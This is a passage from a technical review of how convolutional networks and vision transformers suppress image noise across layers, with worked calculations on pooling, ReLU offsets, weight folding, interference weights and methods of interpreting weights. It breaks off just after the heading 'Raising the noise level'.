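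If the change that the noise causes is uncorrelated with the clean activity, the correlation between clean and noisy activity is √(SNR/(1 + SNR)), where the SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance across the layer's units. A correlation of 0.5 then means an SNR of 1/3, so the noise has three times the power of the signal. For the pixels, the correlation is 0.5 at w = 0.37 if the object and noise images have equal contrast.

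Some correlation may remain at w = 0, because some units are active for almost any image. Jang and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the correlations to run from 0 to 1. If pure noise gives a correlation of 0.4, for example, the half-correlation point is where the original correlation reaches 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1.

Plotting the half-correlation point against depth shows where the activity becomes more stable, but not how, because averaging, thresholds and error correction can all lower it. Some of the weights responsible may also lie in an earlier layer. For example, suppose one channel in a layer responds to an edge plus a flicker, and another channel responds only to the flicker. The next layer can subtract the second channel from the first. The plot will show an improvement only at that next layer, although the filter depends on both layers.

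### Noise training in VGG-19

Jang and colleagues took a VGG-19 trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs, then trained it further on 16 categories. Training with a single noise level raised accuracy on noisy images but lowered it on clean ones. Mixing clean and noisy images avoided this loss. The improvement was largest when the noisy images had w = 0.2. At w = 0.1, the task was too hard to learn.

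For the main network, they mixed clean images with images in Gaussian noise and images in spatially correlated noise, with w between 0.2 and 0.99 for both types of noise. They fitted a straight line to the layers' half-correlation points. The table gives the line's slope, which is the average change in w per layer.

| Noise in the test image | Standard network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|
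| Gaussian | +0.008 | −0.017 |
| Correlated | +0.012 | −0.002 |

In the standard network, each layer made the disturbance slightly worse on average. In the noise-trained network, the half-correlation point for Gaussian noise fell by about 0.3 between the first layer and the last. For correlated noise it barely changed, so training mainly stopped the noise from growing.

The two networks had similar half-correlation points in the first few layers and diverged starting at the fourth convolutional layer. Layers 1 to 3 of the two networks were also about equally good at matching brain scans of eight people who viewed clean and noisy objects, but from layer 4 on, the noise-trained network matched the scans better.

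The researchers also trained a classifier on each layer's responses to clean images and tested it on noisy ones. Again, the networks differed most in the middle and later layers. In the standard network, the classifiers for later layers tolerated more noise, although the correlations showed the opposite trend. Noise disturbed the later layers' responses more, but those layers also make the categories easier to tell apart, so their responses were still more useful for naming the object.

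A comparison of the weights before and after noise training showed almost no change in layer 1, clear changes in layers 2 to 17, and almost none in the last two layers. The comparison used canonical correlation, which finds weighted combinations that match between two sets of weights, so it can miss a change in their overall size. If the comparison left out the biases, it would also miss a threshold that moved while its kernel stayed the same.

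### Pooling as an explanation

Jang and colleagues suggest that the noise-trained network combines signals over larger and larger regions, so that independent noise cancels. They inferred this from the profile and did not test whether the changed weights average more.

It is plausible that deeper layers remove more of the noise, because their units can average over more pixels. VGG-19 has 3 by 3 kernels, so a first-layer unit covers only nine pixels per colour channel, and averaging them can raise the SNR of a flat patch by a factor of 9 at most. By the fourth layer, after one pooling step, a unit covers 14 by 14 pixels, and the limit rises to 196. But the standard network has the same kernels and pooling steps and still amplifies noise, so the noise-trained network must have learned to use these regions differently.

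The results for correlated noise fit the pooling account, since averaging neighbours does little against noise that they share, but they also show that the account is incomplete. The correlated noise had the average amplitude spectrum of the test images, so for a typical image the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was the same at every frequency. A filter that only strengthens some frequencies and weakens others therefore leaves the overall SNR unchanged. Yet the noise-trained network beat all 20 people even in this noise. It probably used structure that the images have and the noise lacks because its phases are random, such as the way edges line up along a contour.

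The improvement is specific to the type of noise used in training, which also suggests that the network learns more than one filter. A network trained only on correlated noise became better at recognising photographs with their low frequencies removed, but worse at recognising photographs with their high frequencies removed. A low-pass filter would have had the opposite effect. The network trained on both types of noise improved on the first kind of photograph without getting worse on the second.

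### Noise injected at a hidden layer

Another way to locate filtering is to add noise directly to a hidden layer and follow it from there. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, did this with a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to a layer's input, with a length equal to 10% of the length of that input, and measured the relative error in every later layer:

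‖noisy activity − clean activity‖ / ‖clean activity‖.

The error shrank rapidly as it passed through the layers, wherever they injected the noise.

They explain this by how well the signal lines up with the weights. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix M, Gaussian noise of variance ‖x‖² in each direction gives a ratio of noise power to signal power of

‖M‖²_F ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²,

where ‖M‖²_F is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. A signal along the strong direction gains a factor of 100 in power. The noise, spread over all 100 directions, goes from a total power of 100 to 199, so the SNR rises by a factor of about 50. A signal along any other direction loses about half its SNR.

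This alignment was much better after training than with random weights, especially from layer 8 on. An AlexNet that had memorised randomly shuffled labels was less well aligned than one trained on the correct labels. The damping therefore seems to come from learning what images of a class have in common, and it doesn't require noise in the training images.

Three factors may explain why this seems to contradict the result of Jang and colleagues, whose standard VGG-19 amplified noise. A relative error of 10% corresponds to an SNR of 100, whereas Jang and colleagues measured where the noise overwhelms the signal. Noise that strong switches many ReLUs, so the linear calculation no longer holds. The relative error also counts as signal any activity that is the same for every image, which can make the noise look small. Finally, noise that has passed through several layers is no longer spread evenly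 over all directions, because those layers respond more to some patterns in it than to others.

### How averaging can build up noise

Even a network that learns to average can become more sensitive to noise. The evidence comes from work on smooth deformations, which shift parts of an image slightly without changing what it shows. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) compares how much a network's output changes under such a deformation and under random noise of the same size. R is the squared change under deformation divided by the squared change under noise. Before training, R was about 1. In good image classifiers, training reduced R to between 0.01 and 0.1, and R fell steadily from layer to layer. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2√R.

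R can fall because the network reacts less to deformations or because it reacts more to noise. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, separated the two and found that both happen. They measured noise sensitivity as

G = Mean ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / Mean ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²,

where η is the noise and x₁ and x₂ are two different test images. Architectures with lower test error tended to have a higher G.

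Their explanation combines averaging with the ReLU. Training on CIFAR-10 made the kernels in layers 2 to 6 of an 11-layer VGG network smoother, so these layers partly average over neighbouring positions. This makes the exact position of a feature matter less, which helps classification. Averaging would also cancel zero-mean noise, but the ReLU gives the noise a positive mean. After the ReLU in a unit with zero bias, zero-mean Gaussian noise of standard deviation s has a mean of s/√(2π), or about 0.40s, and a variance of about 0.34s². Averaging n such units with independent noise divides the variance by n but leaves the mean as a constant offset.

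| Units averaged | Offset | Random part (standard deviation) | Share of noise power due to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40s | 0.58s | 32% |
| 9 | 0.40s | 0.19s | 81% |
| 100 | 0.40s | 0.06s | 98% |

If only one of 100 units responds to a small feature, averaging divides the feature's height by 100 but leaves the offset unchanged.

Tomasini and colleagues worked this out for images with two bright pixels on an empty background, where the network has to judge whether the pixels are close together. Suppose each unit in a layer adds up A neighbouring inputs and the layer has L/A units. Rectified noise contributes about 0.40sA to each unit, so its total squared size is proportional to A² × L/A, or AL. The squared size of the signal stays about the same, because each bright pixel still falls in one unit. G therefore grows in proportion to A. Without the ReLU, the noise in each unit would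 have variance proportional to A, and G would stay constant.

Small trained networks followed the predicted growth through most of their layers, but in one of the two versions of the task, the researchers had to inject already rectified noise because ordinary Gaussian noise did not show the predicted trend within the available depth. The calculation also assumes an almost empty background. In a photograph, many units are well above zero, where the ReLU passes both positive and negative noise and creates little offset.

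Max pooling adds its own offset, because the largest of four independent Gaussian noise values is on average 1.03s above zero. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove that average pooling adds no offset to zero-mean noise, though it still passes on one created by an earlier ReLU. They retrained ResNet-50 on five small photograph collections, with either type of pooling after the first layer, and tested it on noisy images. Replacing max pooling with average pooling raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft and from 41.8% to 49.3% on pets, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds. This pooling step follows a ReLU in ResNet-50, so average pooling can help even when it passes on the ReLU's offset.

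### Why the two profiles can both be right

Tomasini and colleagues report that networks with lower test error tend to be more sensitive to noise, even when the training images contain a little noise. Jang and colleagues found that training with noise makes a network more robust, and that this effect grows with depth. The results differ partly because the two studies use different measures.

Suppose a layer has four units, with activity (0, 0, 4, 0) for one clean image and (0, 4, 0, 0) for another. If noise adds 2 to every unit, the first pattern becomes (2, 2, 6, 2). Its correlation with the clean pattern is still 1, because correlation ignores a constant added to every unit. But the squared change is 16 and the squared distance between the two clean patterns is 32, so G is 0.5. The relative error that Arora and colleagues use is 100%. In a real layer, the offset differs between channels,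 so the correlation would fall somewhat, but it would still understate the offset.

The offset is also easier to remove than random variation. A kernel whose weights sum to zero cancels it within a channel, and a negative bias can subtract it if the noise level is known. This is why the SNR defined at the beginning, which uses the variance over noise, excludes a constant offset. But an offset can still cause errors in a network trained on clean images, because its later layers were trained without it.

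The two studies also make different comparisons. Tomasini and colleagues found a trend across architectures that persisted with training noise, but this doesn't show that noise training leaves a given architecture as sensitive as before. They did not measure layer profiles after noise training on photographs. Their training noise was also small, while at w = 0.2 the noise image has four times the weight of the object. The two studies largely agree on networks trained on clean images, since noise also disturbed the standard VGG-19 more in deeper layers.

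### Vision transformers

There are fewer layer profiles for vision transformers. These networks cut the image into square patches, and their first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the patch's pixels. With patches 16 pixels wide, each sum covers 256 pixels, compared with nine in VGG-19, so a transformer could filter out much of the noise in its first layer.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the first-layer kernels are low-pass filters, doubling their width cuts the noise power they pass to about a quarter. They also tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, and report that transformers with larger patches rise further in the accuracy ranking when noise is added. But the accuracies themselves give less support for a benefit from larger patches. The table shows three transformers of the same size and training recipe.

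| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 points |
| 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 points |
| 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 points |

The transformer with the largest patches lost the most accuracy. Either its first layer does not average as the theory assumes, or the lost detail outweighs the benefit of averaging. It still climbed 327 places in the ranking, compared with 27 for the transformer with the smallest patches, but it started much lower and so had more models to overtake.

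*Robust Onion* (2026) looks at deeper layers in transformer-based object detectors. It projects each layer's activity at several noise levels onto a two-dimensional map. The points for different noise levels overlapped more in the deeper layers than in the shallow ones, which suggests that the noise shrinks with depth. But such maps distort distances, and the points would also overlap if the deeper layers had stopped distinguishing between images.

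### The conflict over the first layer

Noise training hardly changed the first layer of VGG-19, but in adversarially trained networks the first layer often shows the most visible change, such as the smooth kernels in AlexNet or the threshold kernels in MNIST and CIFAR networks. One likely reason for the difference is the type of perturbation. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, threshold kernels depended on the type of attack. A network can also reduce random noise by averaging in later layers rather than in the first layer, because units in later layers take input from larger regions.

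Colour could also matter, because the black-and-white edge detectors of the adversarially trained AlexNet reduce noise only if it differs between the three colour channels. Jang and colleagues trained their main network on grey images with identical noise in all three channels.

Another difference is that Jang and colleagues began with a trained network and used a low learning rate of 0.001. The first layer already contained useful edge detectors, and small adjustments may have left them in place. This cannot be the whole explanation, since layers 2 to 17 changed under the same conditions. Once later layers can remove the noise, changing the first layer does little to reduce the error further.

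Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks from random weights on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs. In layer-by-layer measurements, units in these networks preferred coarser patterns than units in networks trained only on sharp photographs. The networks trained with strong blur were also much more robust to several kinds of pixel noise, although they had never trained on noise. Training on blur from the start can therefore shift a network towards low frequencies more broadly, but this may not hold for training on noise, because blur removes fine detail while noise only hides it.

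A network can become more robust even if its first layer stays fixed. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), researchers injected noise into one layer of a trained convolutional network and retrained only the layers after it. This improved robustness to adversarial attacks, and noise in any of the first three layers worked better than noise in later layers. Early injection leaves more layers to retrain, which may explain some of the advantage.

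Adversarial training also changes the deepest layers. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many kernels in those layers of a normal CIFAR network looked like blurring filters, while those of a robust network were more varied. The overall difference in kernel shapes between normal and robust networks was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet, where 0 means identical distributions. The choice of images may therefore explain part of the conflict, although the ImageNet figure leaves out the first layer and comes from smaller, less robust networks. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train one architecture from random weights on the same photographs, once with random noise and once with adversarial perturbations, and compare the first layers.

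## Signs of each mechanism in the weights

Two networks can compute the same function with quite different weights, so we have to put both sets of weights into a standard form before comparing a noise-trained network with any other.

### Putting the weights into a standard form

After training, batch normalisation multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so we can merge it with the convolution before it. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the formulas for this step, called *folding*. If the kernel k has no bias of its own, the folded kernel and bias are

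k̃ = γk/v and b̃ = β − γμ/v.

Here μ and v are the channel's mean and standard deviation from training, and γ and β are the learned multiplier and offset. The size of the raw kernel means little in such a network because batch normalisation divides it out.

ReLU units allow a second change to the weights that keeps the network's function the same. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by c can be offset by multiplying its outgoing weights by c. In a convolutional network, the same c applies to a whole channel. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) used this rescaling to even out the weights of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier whose channels differed greatly in scale. An earlier attempt to store each layer's weights on one 8-bit scale had lowered its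 accuracy from 70.9% to 0.1%.

A convenient standard is to choose c so that the squares of each unit's incoming weights sum to 1. Where a shortcut adds the outputs of several layers, as in a ResNet, all the layers that contribute to a channel must use the same factor.

For example, take a first-layer unit with the Prewitt kernel, whose six non-zero weights are −1 or 1, and pixel noise with σ = 0.1. The convolution has no bias, and batch normalisation has μ = 0.2, v = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = −0.6. Folding doubles the weights and gives a bias of −0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = −1. The kernel's norm is now √(6 × 2²) ≈ 4.9, so we divide the weights and bias by 4.9 and multiply the outgoing weights by 4.9.

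| Form | Non-zero weights | Bias | Noise at the unit | Threshold ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw convolution | ±1 | 0 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Folded | ±2 | −1 | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| Folded and rescaled | ±0.41 | −0.204 | 0.1 | 2.04 |

Noise alone switches this unit on 2.1% of the time. Someone looking only at the raw convolution would wrongly conclude that the unit has no threshold and lets half of the noise values through. Comparing β with the noise from the raw kernel also gives the wrong answer, a threshold of 2.4 standard deviations and a leak of 0.7%. The noise level must be in the units that the first layer receives, since many programs rescale the pixels first.

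A positive bias can also move between layers. If a unit is on for practically every input, we can lower its bias by c and add c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. This doesn't work for a real threshold, because the ReLU sets values below it to zero.

### Averaging

A first-layer kernel that averages well responds strongly to frequencies where the images have more power than the noise, and weakly to the others. To obtain its frequency response K(f), we surround the kernel with zeros and take its Fourier transform. If S(f) and N(f) are the power of the clean images and of the noise at frequency f, the kernel changes the SNR by a factor of

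[Σ |K(f)|² S(f) / Σ |K(f)|² N(f)] ÷ [Σ S(f) / Σ N(f)].

This factor does not depend on the kernel's scale. For a flat patch in independent noise, it equals the gain G.

The kernels (−1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) show why the whole response matters. In both, the squared weights add up to 2, so they let through the same amount of independent noise. But the first has a response of 2 to a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel, while the second has a response of 0. On an edge that rises by the same amount at every pixel, the second kernel responds twice as strongly, so its SNR is four times as high.

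In deeper layers, the inputs are channels rather than pixels, and the noise is no longer independent. There we can treat the layer as one matrix and decompose it, like the Jacobian of a denoiser, into input directions vᵢ with singular values sᵢ. If the noise at the layer's input has covariance Σ and an average variance of n per direction, its overlap with the layer's strong directions is

Σᵢ sᵢ² (vᵢᵀΣvᵢ) / (n Σᵢ sᵢ²).

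A value below 1 means that the layer's strong directions tend to have less noise. Suppose a layer has two input directions, with singular values of 3 and 1 and noise variances of 1 and 9. The overlap is (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/(5 × 10), or 0.36. If the noise variances were swapped, it would be 1.64. The same formula with the signal's covariance gives the signal's overlap, and the layer multiplies the SNR by the signal's overlap divided by the noise's overlap.

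For independent pixel noise of equal strength, vᵀΣv is the same in every direction, so the noise overlap is always 1. The first layer can then filter noise only by favouring directions with more signal. Deeper in the network, the covariances have to be computed from activations, so interpreting the weights there also requires images.

The matrix of a convolutional layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 rows and as many columns. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) describes a shortcut for finding its singular values. The method takes the Fourier transform of the kernel slice for each pair of input and output channels, which gives one 64 by 64 matrix for each of the 1,024 frequencies, and decomposes each of these matrices separately. Together they supply all 65,536 singular values, and each singular vector is a wave of a single frequency with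 fixed proportions across the channels. Reshaping the kernels into one small matrix gives far fewer singular values. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) offers another scalable method that also provides the singular vectors.

Arora and colleagues summarise how well the signal lines up with a layer's weights by the *layer cushion*, which is the smallest value over the training images of

‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖_F ‖x‖),

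where A is the layer's weight matrix, x is its input and ‖A‖²_F is the sum of the squared weights. The weights alone supply a limit, because the squared cushion cannot exceed 1 divided by the *stable rank*, ‖A‖²_F divided by the largest squared singular value. A layer that multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves 99 unchanged has a stable rank of 1.99, compared with 100 for a layer that leaves everything unchanged. But training without input noise also raises the cushion, so a high value does not identify a noise-trained network.

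First-layer kernels also do not show what the whole network does. Heravi and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's first-layer kernels pass high frequencies, but later layers might still remove them. *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response* (2018) therefore measures the frequency response of an entire network to a particular image. This captures the combined effect of the layers but does not show which weights produce it.

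### Thresholds

In the first layer, the sign of a threshold is a negative bias that is large compared with the noise reaching the unit:

−b / (σ‖k‖).

For correlated noise, √(kᵀΣk) replaces σ‖k‖. We can also identify some dead units from the weights alone. If the pixels lie between 0 and 1, a unit's largest possible total is the sum of its positive weights plus its bias. If this maximum is negative, the unit is dead. For the folded Prewitt unit it is 6 − 1 = 5, so a strong enough edge can switch the unit on.

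The ratio can mislead in deeper layers, because noise that has passed through a ReLU has a positive mean. Suppose a unit adds up nine inputs that contain only rectified noise, which had a standard deviation of 1 before the ReLU. Their sum has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.75. A bias of −3.6 looks like a threshold of two standard deviations, but it only cancels the mean, and noise still switches the unit on about half the time. A real threshold of two standard deviations needs a bias of about −7.1. The correct ratio is therefore

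−(b + k·m) / √(kᵀΣk),

where m is the mean input when the unit's feature is absent.

Batch normalisation gives a rough estimate of how often a unit is on. Nagel and colleagues (2019) assume that a channel's values before the ReLU follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation γ. The Prewitt unit, with β = −0.6 and γ = 1, would then be on 27% of the time. However, γ includes variation between images as well as noise, so β/γ measures sparsity rather than protection from noise.

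A soft threshold appears as two units with opposite incoming weights, negative biases and outgoing weights of opposite sign. If the biases are zero, the same pair filters nothing, so identifying a soft threshold requires checking the biases as well as the kernels.

### Redundancy

Two units are duplicates if their incoming weights point in the same direction and their biases match after rescaling. For the copies to help against noise, the next layer's weights on them must also have the same sign.

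For example, unit A has incoming weights (2, 4), a bias of −2 and outgoing weights (1, 3). Unit B has incoming weights (1, 2), a bias of −1 and outgoing weights (2, 6). B's incoming weights and bias are half of A's, and its outgoing weights are twice A's. When we rescale each unit so that its incoming weights have norm 1, all the numbers match, so the units make identical contributions to the next layer. The cosine of the angle between two weight vectors doesn't depend on their scale, so it is a good first test, but we need to rescale the units before comparing their biases or their shares of the output.

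In a convolutional network, the redundancy that helps against pixel noise may be inside a single channel, whose units apply the same kernel to different pixels. The next layer averages over these units with a kernel slice that reads this channel and has weights of the same sign at several neighbouring positions.

Looking for similar weights also finds only the simplest kind of redundancy. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds that depend on the data: the activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, or several ReLUs may be on for exactly the same inputs. Units can meet either condition without having similar weights, so finding this redundancy requires activations.

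### Why one layer may not show error correction

The two ReLUs in C(z), the function that rounds a feature to 0 or 1, are the simplest case. Their incoming weights and biases alone make them look like near-duplicates with different thresholds. Their outgoing weights are also needed to show that they combine into a step that is flat at both ends.

Superposition hides even this pattern. The correcting units in the design by Hänni and colleagues take random mixtures of features as input, so their weights look random unless we know the feature directions.

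The correction may also be gradual. If each of ten layers removes 20% of the disturbance that reaches it, about 11% remains at the end. Each layer's weights would show only a slight contraction along certain directions, which could easily have other causes. Reading the weights can suggest where to look for error correction, but the evidence has to come from disturbing the activations and measuring whether the disturbance shrinks in later layers.

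### Twins, untrained networks and several seeds

Smoothing kernels, negative biases and redundant units also occur in networks that never trained on noise, so the most important control is a *twin*, a network with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on the same images in the same order but without the noise. If the noise-trained network began as an existing classifier, the twin needs the same amount of further training on clean images. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of noise with that of extra training.

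Several pairs with different random seeds are needed because separately trained networks vary. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that the average activity of units in the same layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. In one network, kernels for black and blue patches gave the largest responses, but this was not true of the other networks. First-layer kernels for low frequencies also generally responded more strongly than those for high frequencies, so this pattern alone does not show that a network was trained on noise.

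Pairing lets us compare each noise-trained network with its own twin. If noise had no effect, five pairs would still all differ in the same direction by chance one time in 16, and six pairs one time in 32. Thousands of kernels from a single pair do not replace additional seeds, because those kernels developed together.

An untrained network shows what the architecture does by itself. Pooling, for example, filters noise whatever the weights are. Five steps of 2 by 2 mean pooling, with no learned layers between them, average 1,024 pixels and reduce the power of independent noise by a factor of 1,024.

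Kernel size has a less direct effect. For kernels with random weights of mean zero, the gain G on a flat patch averages 1 at any size. It is always 1 for a kernel that reads one pixel, but it varies among larger kernels. If the weights come from a bell curve, about 3.5% of 3 by 3 kernels have a gain above 4. A layer of 64 such kernels would contain about two fairly good averaging kernels by chance, and later layers could learn to use them even if only those layers were trained.

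Even the familiar edge detectors can form with little influence from the training images. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites work in which convolutional networks developed striped, edge-like filters when trained on random noise patterns. It also cites evidence that networks with random starting weights work well for restoring images.

### Interference weights

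Some weights in a trained network connect unrelated features. We calculate the connection between two features, called a *virtual weight*, by multiplying the matrices on the path between them. If the features are in superposition, their overlaps also affect the product.

Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and the network only has to pass each one on. The virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1. The six virtual weights between different features should be 0, but are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These six are *interference weights*. They are present in the network, but only as by-products of fitting three features into two dimensions.

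In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits group, trained a network to represent 100 rarely active features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice with different seeds and compared the virtual weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy model, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. They call their results very preliminary.

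In the second study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same difficulty in a trained language model. They expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights and gave each virtual weight two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions, and *helpfulness* is how much removing it raises the loss.

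The largest virtual weight from the text fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide than size because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of 3.33. Pruning by size did much worse.

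The model was still complex. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which implies far more helpful weights than the original model had parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better features would help more than improving the score.

Neither study used a convolutional network, but the problem should arise wherever features share units. In a noise-trained classifier, a large weight from a smooth early channel to a later edge detector might be interference. These results suggest two ways to check. The first is to train networks with other seeds, match their features, and see whether the connection reappears. The second is to weight each connection by how active its source is and how much the output depends on its target.

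### Parameters that do no work

Other parameters have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues call a network *degenerate* when many different settings of its parameters compute the same function. If the activations entering a layer with 64 inputs always lie within ten directions, the weights along the other 54 can take any value without changing the layer's output. These weights may still hold their random starting values, which a measure of smoothness or size would include.

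Training noise removes some of this freedom, because it reaches directions that clean images never use. A weight along such a direction doesn't affect the clean twin's error but adds to the noise-trained network's error, so training with noise should shrink it. Part of the difference between the twins may therefore be a sign of filtering that has no effect on clean images. We can separate this part from the rest by measuring each layer twice, once using only the directions that clean activations occupy and once using those that noisy activations occupy.

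### Effects spread over several layers

A filter may also depend on weights in different layers, as when one layer detects flicker and the next subtracts it. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiply the weights of adjacent layers, ignoring the ReLUs or replacing them with linear steps. The resulting *expanded weights* show how a unit depends on channels several layers earlier. In GoogLeNet (called InceptionV1 in the article), they revealed a unit that detects the absence of colour at the centre of its patch, a pattern that was hard to see in the separate layers.

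Expanded weights suit averaging, which is linear, but they can completely fail to show a gate. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) responds to strong values of either sign, but its expanded weight is zero because, without the ReLUs, its two paths have weights of 1 and −1, which cancel. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in GoogLeNet's boundary detectors, which respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. They suggest using the derivatives for particular images instead, or looking for the largest derivative that any image can produce.

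Smoothness is a poor sign of learned averaging here too. Voss and colleagues report that expanded weights across several layers typically have a smooth spatial structure, so a smooth result needs comparison with the twin before it counts as evidence.

### Randomness in the weights is a different problem

Other researchers remove "noise" from the weights themselves. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, compared the singular values and vectors of trained weight matrices with the predictions for purely random matrices. In one network's first hidden layer, which had 1,024 units, only the largest 14.3% of singular values had vectors that clearly differed from random. Setting the small singular values to zero hardly affected accuracy.

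The main application was reducing the effect of label noise. When some CIFAR-10 training images had shuffled labels, the network stored much of what it memorised in singular values of intermediate size. Removing these and reducing the largest ones raised test accuracy by up to 6%. The method did not help networks that had trained for much longer, or a VGG-19 pretrained on ImageNet.

This procedure looks for parts of the weights that carry no learned information, but it doesn't test whether the remaining weights reduce noise in an image. A layer that copies every pixel has no randomness in its weights but passes all the noise. Random-looking components may also pass very little of it. Suppose a layer has ten directions with a singular value of 1 and 90 with a singular value of 0.1. If the input noise is independent with variance 1, the total variance of the output noise is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9,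 so removing all 90 weak directions lowers it by only 8%. Better accuracy after cleaning the weights is therefore not evidence that the network filters noise from its inputs.

### Decomposing the weights or training them to be sparse

Two newer methods aim to make weights easier to read. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, introduced by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, writes all the weights of a network as a sum of components. It trains these components to meet three conditions:

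- Together they add up to the original weights.
- Only a few of them are needed to reproduce the network's output for any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, meaning that it uses few directions and few layers.

A component can span several layers, which would suit a filter that also spans several. The method recovered the expected components in three toy networks. Bhagat and colleagues later explained one of these networks, which has 50 units and 100 functions, by its mixing term, so the expected answer for that network may have been incomplete.

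The method is also poorly suited to noise filtering. Braun and colleagues did not decompose the biases, which store the thresholds. The second condition separates mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs, but a noise filter may work on every image. A mixture of clean and noisy images might help, but only if the network filters the two differently.

The other method changes how the model is trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. For 20 simple tasks, the parts of a sparse model needed for each task had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

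One of these circuits combines averaging with a threshold. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the preceding text, and applies a threshold to the average. The researchers predicted from this that long lists would dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did fail on longer lists. An interpretation of a noise filter should also allow predictions of this kind.

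However, sparse training could change the noise-filtering mechanism being studied. Averaging uses many weights, so limiting their number makes averaging harder and may push the network towards using thresholds instead. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, which could reduce this problem, but they describe the results as preliminary. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which the small circuits did not always reflect what the model computed.

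The examples of expanded weights come from GoogLeNet, those of parameter decomposition from toy networks, and those of sparse training from language models. None of the three papers applies its method to a convolutional network trained on noisy images, though later work may have done so.

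## Experiments that tell the mechanisms apart

Mechanisms that are hard to tell apart in the weights may still predict different experimental results. Working through a small task by hand shows where those predictions differ.

### Three detectors for one patch

Suppose a detector has to tell whether a 3 by 3 patch is all 0 or all 1. The numbers for the following three designs are calculated from this invented example, not measured.

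- *Detector A* averages the nine pixels.
- *Detector B* applies ReLU(x − 0.6) to each pixel x, then averages the nine results.
- *Detector C* averages nine copies of one pixel.

On clean patches, A and C output 0 or 1, and B outputs 0 or 0.4, so all three are always right. The table gives the standard deviation of their output on an all-0 patch with Gaussian noise. The leak rate is the share of B's pixels that the noise lifts above 0.6.

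| Noise | A | B | B's leak rate | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, independent in each pixel | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.13% | 0.2 |
| 0.6, independent in each pixel | 0.2 | 0.052 | 15.9% | 0.6 |
| 0.2, the same in every pixel | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.13% | 0.2 |

Averaging nine independent errors divides their standard deviation by three, so A's output noise is a third of the pixel noise in the first two rows. When all the pixels share the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it. B's leak rate doesn't change, because the threshold applies to each pixel separately. Its output noise is still tiny, but it triples because any leak now occurs in all nine pixels at once. C always passes on all the noise from its one pixel.

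C's copies become useful when the noise arises inside the detector. If the pixels are clean but each copy has independent noise of 0.2, the average has noise of 0.067. Adding the pixel noise of 0.2 brings the total to 0.21, compared with 0.28 for a single copy.

An experiment that used only all-1 patches would not reveal B's threshold. On an all-1 patch with independent noise of 0.2, nearly all of B's pixels are above the threshold, and its output noise is about 0.065, almost the same as A's. B's response is also only 0.4 instead of 1, so B is noisier than A relative to the signal.

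### Raising the noise level

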